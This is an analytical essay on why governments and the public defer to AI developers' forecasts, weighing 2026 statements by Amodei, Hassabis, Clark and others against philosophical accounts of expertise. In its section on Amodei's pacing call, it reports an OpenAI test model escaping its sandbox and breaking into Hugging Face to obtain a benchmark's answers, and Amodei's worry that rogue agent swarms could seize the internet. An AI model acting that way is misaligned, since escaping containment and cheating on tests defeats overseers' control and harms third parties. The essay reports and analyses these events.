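# How AI developers acquire authority over forecasts of their own technology

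## What AI developers forecast and who acts on it

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their leaders also make some of the most closely followed predictions about the technology. They publish essays, give interviews, testify to legislatures and release figures from their own laboratories. Governments, investors, journalists and rival companies respond, often within a day.

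The field calls these companies developers or labs. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also builds models. Nvidia is mainly a supplier that sells chips to most of the others, but its executives' predictions reach much the same audience. Developers sell access to models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text and other data to do things like answer questions and write software. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using a web browser or other tools.

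### Four kinds of forecast

Some forecasts concern capabilities, meaning what AI will be able to do. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a night in 2023 when early research results convinced him that people now alive would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Developers often support such forecasts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks used to compare models.

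A timeline puts a date on a stated level of ability. The most commonly named level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ and some executives prefer their own label. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "Powerful AI". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that it was likely to arrive if scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers spend more computing power on them, held for another year or two. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 his co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% or greater chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

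Risk forecasts concern how likely or severe a harm will be. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), on 28 July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability in the hands of ordinary people, as a safeguard against a future in which a few companies and governments hold control. Economic forecasts cover jobs, growth and markets. Amodei's June essay also includes an economic forecast, in which he saw a "decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts to prevent it.

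Clark's forecast depends on the term "recursive self-improvement", which broadly means AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the term only for the end point, an AI system that can design and develop its successor with no human help, and stated, "We are not there yet". In September, Amodei used the same term for the process that leads there, and wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. Both statements can be true, but anyone who read them in order could easily conclude that Anthropic had crossed a threshold over the summer, when part of what had changed was the definition.

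### Forecasts, plans, warnings and sales claims

Strictly speaking, a forecast is a statement about what will happen, with a date or a probability, that events can confirm or refute. Clark's prediction meets that standard, but Zuckerberg's does not, because nothing that happens in any given year would show it to be wrong. Much of what developers publish about the future is closer to one of three related things.

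A plan is different from a forecast. An executive who announces "we will build this by 2028" is stating an intention, and missing the date may show only that the company changed its mind or ran out of money. The two are harder to separate in AI because developers, unlike meteorologists, help to bring about what they predict. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases Pachocki as believing that researchers can steer which capabilities arrive, and that so far they have mostly steered towards recursive self-improvement.

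A warning is a claim that something could happen unless people act to prevent it. Warnings are hard to score because one that people heed looks afterwards much like a false alarm. Nearly all of Amodei's statements about risk are warnings, and he explains why in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, because he thinks the odds depend on what developers and governments do. On that view, a probability of catastrophe is close to meaningless unless it specifies what people do in the meantime.

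A sales claim describes a product or a company to people who might pay for it. One example is Anthropic's figure for its "total addressable market", the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer. The figure was $30 trillion, according to Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). It concerns the future but has no date.

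Clark's sentence about 2028 serves as a forecast, a plan, a warning and an advertisement. The forecast has a date and odds, so people can check it on 31 December 2028 if they agree on what "fully" training a successor means. A miss would not refute him, because forecasts at 60% should fail four times in ten, and judging them fairly requires a good many. The sentence is also something like a plan, since Anthropic reports that it is delegating a growing share of its development work to AI. Clark means it as a warning as well. In June he and a colleague, Marina Favaro, set out the trend in a post that Fortune (2026) described as urging an industry-wide pause. The sentence also advertises the product. Fortune noted that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an investor who believes Clark has a reason to buy them. All of this can be true even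 if Clark is sincere, since legislators and fund managers will interpret the same words differently.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The best example of how such statements spread is from September 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by then, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers had already signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Pachocki's essay followed on 6 September. Later that week Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

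On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly doing the work of building the next generation of AI. He also cited a July 2026 incident at a competitor, in which an AI system that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, to obtain the benchmark's answers.

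Amodei interpreted the incident as the act of a swarm, a large group of agents working together. He extrapolated that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could do catastrophic damage. His "worry" was that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

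Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei insisted that pacing does not mean halting. He also explained why he had changed his mind since 2023, when others first proposed a pause. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so researchers could have done little with the extra time, but he believed another year or two of study could now greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic immediately committed itself only to the evaluators, who do not by themselves slow development. Umoh pointed out in *AI leaders are warning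 the race is dangerous* that the actual limits depended on the whole industry acting together.

Amodei thought the capability described in his sentence about the internet might exist by some time between about March and September 2027, if AI systems remained as unruly as the one in July. He did not predict an attack, so he will not have been wrong if September 2027 passes without one. Little of this appeared in the press. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* carried the line "AI leaders warn rapid advances could let rogue agents seize the internet", which left out the time window and the conditions and attributed one man's worry to several leaders.

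### What outsiders could check

To support the claim that AI had sped up, Amodei linked to two documents from developers, Pachocki's essay and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's document combined public benchmarks, which outsiders can examine, with internal data that the company had not released before. According to the internal data, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic can check those figures, and they measure the volume of code, which can grow eightfold without an eightfold increase in progress. The document also appeared in early June, so it is poor evidence for an acceleration that began around the summer. OpenAI had released a more recent assessment of its own work on 8 September, when it estimated that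 its AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers put in, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

Outsiders knew more about the July incident, though not at first. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that month, in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that outsiders could not fully assess how the failure had happened without more information from OpenAI. Experts also disagreed about what it meant. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, thought the system had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" for behaviour so far outside OpenAI's intentions, but did not assume that the model had malicious goals of its own. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had published an investigation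 by the time Amodei wrote, and he linked to it.

Amodei offered his judgement for the remaining step, from a break-in at one company to the whole internet within a year. He was open about this, writing "in my opinion" and "my worry". But he gave no calculation for the figure of 6 to 12 months, and readers cannot tell whether it came from tests of unreleased models, a trend line or a hunch informed by twelve years in the field. Those sources would deserve very different amounts of trust. The risk report he linked to elsewhere in the essay is redacted.

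### Who responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks and that his company would also admit independent evaluators. Altman also said in an interview that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. *'Dario is right'* (Bates, 2026) took its headline from Musk's reply. Within hours, the heads of three competing developers had endorsed the warning. Their agreement is some evidence for it, since each can see inside a different company, but it is weaker evidence than three independent opinions because all three build the same kind of system under the same commercial pressures.

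The White House was less receptive. On Sunday 13 September, President Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance acknowledged the risks were real but compared the companies' requests for regulation to a "Trojan horse". But fears about cyberattacks had already pushed officials into improvised regulation twice that summer, over models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI, according to a July column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By November, according to Amodei, a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

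David Sacks, co-chair of the council that advises the president on science and technology, replied to Altman and Amodei in a post quoted in MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026): "I don't see what you see in the lab." He said that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down, and that they needed nobody's permission. Sacks said he suspected their motives, but he had no rival estimate. The leaders of the House of Representatives were in much the same position. Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted to slow down, and cited as his authority what "the CEOs have recently acknowledged".

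Karpf objected to all this, arguing that an industry should not set its own speed limit, least of all under the guidance of the company currently ahead. His objection also raises the question of why a company's own account of its technology should carry so much weight. Only the developers could measure whether their internal work had accelerated since the summer, and politicians who wanted opposite things from them mostly based their arguments on what the developers had chosen to disclose.

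## Epistemic authority and the argument for deferring to developers

Hakeem Jeffries treated the chief executives as authorities when he cited their own words as grounds for slowing AI down. Philosophers call this kind of standing epistemic authority. A person has it when others accept a claim because that person made it, without checking the reasons. Most of what anyone believes about medicine or ancient history rests on it.

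Epistemic authority is easily confused with expertise, influence, credibility and legal power. Expertise is real knowledge of a subject and the skill to apply it to new questions. A technician who runs a developer's internal tests may have more expertise than anyone else, but if nobody outside the company has heard of her, nobody defers to her. Influence is the power to change what people do, and it doesn't require belief. A false rumour can make a share price collapse even if traders don't believe it, because each expects the others to sell. Credibility is being believable on a particular occasion. A passer-by who saw a car crash has credibility, even though she has no special knowledge of cars and the police will still check her account against the skid marks. A judge has the legal power to order a company to hand over its test results, but may not be able to understand them. The leader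 of a tiny sect can have complete epistemic authority over a dozen followers about the age of the universe without knowing anything about it, convincing anyone else or changing what the followers do.

The leaders of AI companies have a good deal of all these kinds of influence except legal power, so when a government acts on their predictions, it can be hard to tell which kind led it to do so.

Having epistemic authority is also different from deserving it. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski explains when people should defer. According to Baril's review, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski took her model from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. One of her conditions is preemption, which means that the authority's belief replaces my other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. Another is content-independence, which means that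 if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had just as much reason to believe the opposite. Deference of this kind is justified when I judge conscientiously that a belief I take from the authority will survive my later reflection better than one I work out myself. Even a thermometer can be an authority in this sense, but Zagzebski adds that when a person tells us something, we have to trust both their accuracy and their sincerity.

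Suppose a senator's staff have studied the July break-in at Hugging Face and concluded that it showed carelessness at OpenAI more than a new kind of danger. If the senator then accepts Amodei as an authority on the subject, preemption requires her to set her staff's reasons aside entirely. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that replacing all of one's reasons in this way causes problems. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that people should neither always add an authority's view to their own reasons nor always substitute it for them. This middle course suits AI forecasts better, because the senator can take a developer's word for what a model did in testing and still keep her own view of how Congress or a foreign government will respond.

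### The layperson's problem

Plato's Socrates asked how someone who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when the novice lacks the time or ability to become an expert. He distinguished a real expert, who has many true beliefs about a field and can apply them to new questions, from a "reputational expert", whom people widely believe to be one. The novice sees only the reputation. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments each side presents, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

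Arguments give novices only limited help in judging experts, because much of an expert's reasoning depends on claims that only other experts can assess. Goldman thought a novice could still see some sign of superior knowledge when one side of a debate answers every objection and the other does not, though he warned that a well-coached speaker can imitate this. Developers often give too little argument to judge, as with Amodei's unexplained figure of 6 to 12 months.

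Agreement can be powerful evidence or none, and Goldman used probability theory to show why. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The weight of X's opinion is the probability that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that X would believe H if H were false:

P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)

When Y agrees, the novice multiplies this by a second ratio, which takes X's opinion as given:

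P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not-H)

If Y would follow X whether or not H were true, the second ratio equals one and Y's agreement adds no further evidence for H. The same holds if Y follows X only some of the time, provided Y is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

How much agreement among executives should change an outsider's estimate depends on how independently they reached their views. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider gives a 25% chance to the claim that AI progress has sharply accelerated, and thinks an executive is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing one executive make the claim should raise the outsider's estimate to 40%. Hearing three who reached the same view independently should raise it to 73%. If the other two would have followed the first whether or not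 the claim was true, the estimate should stay at 40%. If they were only partly influenced by the first, so that each had a 90% chance of endorsing the claim if it was true and a 70% chance if it was false, the estimate should reach about 52%.

Altman's endorsement of Amodei in September falls somewhere in between. Altman had OpenAI's own results as evidence, which Goldman would count as a partly separate route to the same belief. But Goldman also noted that people in the same field often absorb ideas from the same third parties, which makes full independence rare.

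Credentials and prizes certify only what the experts who awarded them examined. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The prize is excellent evidence that he understands protein structure prediction, but weak evidence that he can forecast when AGI will arrive.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could have arisen without anyone lying, since companies may have paid mostly for studies of drugs that already looked promising, and researchers may have interpreted ambiguous results favourably. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because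 the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

Goldman suspected that track records might be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. A novice in 2000 could not have checked a prediction that a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it by looking up. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can tell that they must know something, without learning astronomy. This method depends on the predictions coming due and the novice remembering them, and Goldman accepted that these conditions would be met only occasionally.

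### Building AI and forecasting it

Goldman also counted feats of engineering as evidence of expertise, since almost every possible sequence of steps for landing a spacecraft on the Moon would fail, and guesswork would not find one that works. AI developers have achieved feats of this kind, and it would be unreasonable to ignore them. But the engineers who could put people on the Moon in 1969 were not especially good at predicting when anyone would go back, because that depended on budgets and politics. A timeline for AGI depends on research that developers understand well, but also on how fast factories can make chips, how long investors keep paying and whether governments intervene. Goldman (2018) later proposed defining expertise by what an expert can do for laypeople through special knowledge or skill. On that definition, a researcher whose knowledge of models does not improve anyone's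 estimate of the future is an expert on models but not on forecasting.

The habits that make people good at building AI may also make them bad at forecasting it. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, trains large networks of simple units on examples. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues that deep learning's practitioners succeeded by applying the same general methods to one problem after another and outlasting sceptics, so they expect to solve the next problem too. The essay cites self-driving cars as an unfulfilled promise, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. On that point, the practitioners' faith in trend lines served them better than caution would have. The essay also argues that people who have never worked in a profession are poorly placed to predict what automation will do to it, and that objection does not depend on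 how fast models improve. Even if a model can do most of a nurse's paperwork, the number of nurses will still depend on hospitals, patients and the law.

Closeness to a technology also affects how sure people are of it. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, studied how different groups judged the accuracy of American nuclear missiles and rejected the idea that confidence rises steadily the nearer one gets. As a reading group's post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), explains, the people who produce the knowledge are often less sure of it than committed users, who rely on it without producing it. Outsiders whom the technology has alienated are the most doubtful. One example is Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, who preferred bombers and made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue in his campaign. The trough is the dip where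 committed users sit on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

In AI, the producers would be the researchers who train and test models, and the committed users would include sales staff, investors and officials whose plans assume that the technology works. If the pattern holds there too, a forecast should lose its doubts as people further from the laboratory repeat it. Something like this happened in September, when Amodei's conditional worry about the internet became a headline about "AI leaders". Anyone who wants to defer to the researchers should go back to what they said and adopt their doubts as well as their conclusions.

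The trough is a rough guide at best, and closeness to a technology doesn't guarantee modesty or accuracy about it. The reading group's post objected that Goldwater's doubts had more to do with politics than with distance, so a single axis mixes the two. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that producers and users were hard to tell apart, and that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the flaws in their own models. Both objections apply to AI. Anthropic's engineers use Claude to build Claude, so they are both producers and users, and a chief executive may be a trained researcher who also has to raise money.

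### The argument in four premises

People who defer to developers about the future of AI seldom spell out why. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Developers have relevant knowledge that outsiders lack.
2. They say what they believe on the strength of that knowledge.
3. Their forecasts have been more accurate than other people's.
4. Nobody could give the same knowledge to someone free of the developers' interests.

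If all four hold, people who cannot check the reasons should accept developers' forecasts over their own estimates and anyone else's. This applies only to subjects on which developers have shown their accuracy, and only while nobody independent can have the same knowledge. It does not give developers the right to decide what happens next. Access to a model cannot settle whether new medicines are worth a 10% chance of catastrophe, because that is a question about values. Karpf's complaint that the industry sets its own speed limit would still apply even if all the industry's forecasts came true.

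If outsiders turned out to know as much as developers, a good forecasting record would still be a reason to listen to developers, even if no one knew how they had achieved it. But developers would have no better claim to trust than outsiders with an equal record.

Suppose instead that developers know more but slant what they say. Their opinions are then less reliable, but their data remain useful if someone can check them. The sensible response is to ask for test results and documents, and to give extra weight to admissions that go against the speaker's interest. Sacks came close to this position in September, when he granted that Altman and Amodei could see things he could not and then questioned their motives.

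If developers' forecasts prove no more accurate than other people's, their reports of what a model did last month are still valuable evidence, but their predictions of when AGI will arrive deserve no special deference. If their forecasting record is too short to judge, the case for deference rests only on their knowledge and candour, and a cautious listener will treat their forecasts as one serious opinion among several.

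If someone independent could have the same knowledge, deferring to developers makes sense only as a stopgap. Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators are interesting partly because a developer that can admit outsiders to its laboratories and show them what its staff see has largely disproved the premise that only developers can have this knowledge.

### A weather forecaster who sells umbrellas

Suppose the owner of a town's only weather station also runs its only umbrella shop. She alone can read the instruments, and she sells more umbrellas when she forecasts rain, so the town has good reason to be suspicious of her.

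People can use the weather forecaster's predictions anyway. She makes one every day, and by evening everyone knows whether it rained. After a year or two, people notice that it rains about half the time when she gives a 70% chance and almost never when she gives 10%. Her high numbers are too high, but her forecasts still separate wet days from dry ones far better than an almanac that gives a 30% chance every day. So people learn to treat her 70% as 50% and plan around that. They don't have to decide whether greed or pessimism inflates her numbers. If they dislike relying on her, they can buy a second set of instruments and have a schoolteacher run it.

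People can still trust her despite a conflict of interest because she makes frequent forecasts that are quick to check, and she errs in a known direction. AI developers make few dated forecasts, and the most important ones take years to check, so nobody can yet work out a correction like reading 70 as 50. Even the direction of the correction is unclear, because a developer may gain either by exaggerating how powerful its technology will be or by playing down the danger. A short record therefore weakens the case for trusting developers more than a conflict of interest does by itself.

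### Two insiders at Davos

In January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appeared together at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked whether they stood by the timelines they had given a year earlier. According to the forum's transcript, Amodei had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. He did not think that prediction would prove far off, and later said AI would be better than humans at everything in perhaps one to two years, or a little longer. Hassabis had given a 50% chance that a system with all of humans' cognitive capabilities would exist by the end of the decade. He kept to that estimate, and later described his timeline as five to ten years.

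Amodei and Hassabis both gave reasons for their forecasts. Amodei expected models that were good at coding and AI research to speed up the development of the next models, in a loop. He thought a model might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within 6 to 12 months, although chip manufacturing and training time would still slow the loop down. Hassabis agreed about coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. In the natural sciences, he said, checking a prediction may require an experiment, which takes time. He also suspected that one or two ingredients were missing, including the ability to come up with new questions or theories. He considered it an open question whether the loop could close with no human in it.

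Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Hassabis counted working robots as part of AGI, which adds hardware delays. Amodei, however, thought the difference depended on how soon AI could use its coding ability to build better AI. That is a factual question about AI research, and few people were better placed to answer it than these two men.

A listener who had resolved to defer to developers could not have chosen between the two forecasts on that basis, because Amodei and Hassabis both had inside knowledge, long experience and a laboratory at the frontier. If she had heard only one of them, the date she believed would have depended on which one. Goldman's novice cannot reasonably believe two incompatible claims, so she has to return to the men's arguments, interests and records, and to her own judgement. Preemption would have had her discard those reasons. Deferring wholly to Amodei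 would not have settled the matter either, because he told the audience "it's possible he's just right and I'm just wrong".

The disagreement is also evidence that inside knowledge is not enough to predict when AGI will arrive, since two people with so much of it gave forecasts several years apart. Perhaps each had seen different results, and Anthropic's models were improving faster at coding. In that case each was a reliable source on his own company, but an outsider would have needed to hear both before estimating anything about the industry.

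A government that believed in one to two years would have had to act almost at once, while Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years would have left time to negotiate. Amodei wished that the world had five to ten years, but said it could not simply slow down to that pace because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He wanted to stop selling them chips. Hassabis also favoured a slightly slower pace, with international cooperation on minimum safety standards.

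Forecasts about jobs were further outside both men's expertise. Amodei stood by an earlier warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Hassabis expected new and perhaps better jobs to appear in the near term, as with earlier technologies. Minton Beddoes pointed out that the economic studies she had seen attributed the recent rise in American unemployment to over-hiring after the pandemic. Hassabis said he was constantly surprised that more professional economists were not working on what AGI would bring, which suggests that the knowledge most relevant to the jobs forecast lay outside the laboratories.

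An outsider could still give some weight to what the two agreed about. Both expected AI to become enormously powerful, probably within about ten years, and both expected coding to change first. Rivals who disagree in public about the date are unlikely to be copying each other on the rest. But they share a field, a literature and an ambition, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected people would be.

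By October the gap had narrowed. The Free Press Journal (October 2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Hassabis now expected AGI within two to three years. How much weight others should give his new forecast depends on why he changed his mind. If results inside Google DeepMind persuaded him, the forecast is partly independent confirmation, which counts as further evidence under Goldman's second ratio. If he was moving with the rest of the industry, it adds little. Outsiders cannot tell from the date alone which of these happened.

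## What developers know that outsiders do not

Hassabis had seen results that his listeners had not, whatever his reason for changing his date. Developers have relevant knowledge that outsiders lack, so the first premise of the argument for deference is true. But that knowledge comes in several kinds, and a fact that helps predict next spring's models may be nearly useless for predicting AI in 2031.

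### Six kinds of inside knowledge

Most obviously, developers know about models they have not yet released. They test a new model, and often have their own staff work with it, for weeks or months before they sell it, so the staff already know roughly what the public will learn at launch. Developers also have versions that customers never get. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let METR's testers use what it called a "railfree" version and read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

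Developers can see from training runs, the long computations that produce a model, whether the scaling laws are holding. If a very large run falls short of what those laws predict, they know well before a disappointing product goes on sale that progress may be slowing. This helps them forecast a year or so ahead, because each model usually builds on the last.

Developers set computing budgets well in advance because data centres take a long time to plan and build. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year. Outsiders can see that total but not how Alphabet divides its chips between training new models and running existing ones for customers, and a timeline for AI progress depends on that division.

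Usage data cover what customers ask models to do and where the models fail. These data are most helpful for economic forecasts, but each developer sees only its own customers' usage, not their payrolls. A developer may know that accountants now use its model for most of a tax return without knowing whether any firm has hired fewer accountants.

Companies have little reason to tell rivals which experiments failed. Anyone who reads only published papers sees the ideas that worked, and is likely to overestimate the chance that the next idea will work. A company's own staff know roughly how many attempts each success took, which is probably the most useful thing they know for longer-term forecasts.

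Risk forecasts draw on past incidents. Amodei wrote in September that events similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. An outsider who reads about one break-in learns that they are possible, but not whether they happen once in a thousand test runs or once in a million.

### The 2024 letter and the rules since

*Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported on a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from current and former staff of the two companies. The signatories wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none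 to share it with the public. The signatories did not disclose the information themselves, but asked for protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to take concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts.

At that time, publication depended on promises the companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and repeated in 2024, when they endorsed a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies and signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had apparently broken its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on it. Google's spokesperson did not address whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

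Legislators have since turned some of the promises into duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The act protects staff who report such dangers. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice under that act also agree to estimate when they expect to build a model in a higher tier of risk. Meta declined to sign it.

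Outsiders can therefore read more about a newly released model than they could when the employees wrote. But California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, and neither law requires a company to publish the results of its training runs, how it divides its chips, or how much AI is speeding up its research.

### How far ahead inside knowledge reaches

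Suppose an ability doubles every four months, and a developer's staff see each new model four months before the public does. The staff have already seen one doubling that the public has not. That is two-thirds of the one and a half doublings the public will see over the next six months, but only a fifteenth of the 15 it will see over the next five years.

The four-month pace is realistic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete on its own had been doubling about every four months, after an earlier pace of about seven. Over long periods, uncertainty about the pace matters far more than a head start. Suppose that neither the insider nor the outsider knows whether the ability will keep doubling every four months or slip back to every seven. After T months the fast case will be ahead of the slow one by a factor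 of

2^(T/4 − T/7)

The insider already knows where things will stand in four months, so for the insider T − 4 replaces T.

| Length of forecast | Share of the path the insider has seen | Gap between fast and slow cases, outsider | Gap between fast and slow cases, insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2/3 | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | 1/3 | 2.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 2 years | 1/6 | 5.9-fold | 4.4-fold |
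| 5 years | 1/15 | 86-fold | 64-fold |

The insider's head start shrinks the gap between the fast and slow cases by about a quarter, whatever the length of the forecast. In a six-month forecast, that leaves the insider with very little uncertainty. In a five-year forecast, the insider's fast and slow cases still differ 64-fold, so the insider is nearly as uncertain as the outsider.

This calculation is unfair to insiders in one respect, because it assumes that they have no better idea than anyone else which pace will hold. Someone who knows why progress sped up, how many chips are on order and which ideas have already failed may well have one. Yet at least one of the best-known long forecasts by an insider depends little on such knowledge. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), published in May 2026, argues for its 2028 forecast largely from public benchmarks. These include METR's measurements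 of task length and SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems on which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%. Clark adds from his own experience that the vast majority of people he met at the leading labs and around Silicon Valley now coded entirely through AI. That is useful to know, but an outsider could have made most of the argument from the same charts.

Experts also differ on what to assume about the longer term, and more data from inside a company would settle only some of those differences. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, gathered experts to discuss how far AI could automate AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) describes the assumptions behind their disagreements and the kinds of evidence that might help resolve them.

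Insiders ought to have their greatest long-range advantage in judging whether AI is already shortening the time between generations of AI. If it is, the doubling time in the example will keep falling, and forecasts for 2031 will change completely. The companies hold the evidence, and several of them reported on it during 2026.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. The figure may be right, but a rise in the ratings could come from Claude doing more or from the models giving similar work higher ratings. Outside researchers would have to rate a sample of the same work to tell the difference.

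Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much faster the research goes. Suppose Claude's 26% would otherwise have taken up 26% of the staff's time, Claude now does it instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The research would finish in 74% of the time, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up would be larger if Claude also helps with the rest, and smaller if it mostly leads projects that nobody would otherwise have done. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that it thought its research was significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as without it.

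*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on its new model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning acceleration of the whole process rather than of single steps such as writing code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google reached this conclusion because its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

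The News International reported that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes done mostly by AI had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If the index is sound, the share of changes done mostly by AI can double in five months without visibly affecting the pace of progress.

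In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International reported no measurement to support the remark. He may have been using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps people build its successors. He may also have been thinking of how quickly Google was launching models, since it released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Or AI's contribution may have grown since staff collected the data for the safety report. The safety report deserves more weight than the interview because it bases its conclusion on an index and a stated cause that others can question.

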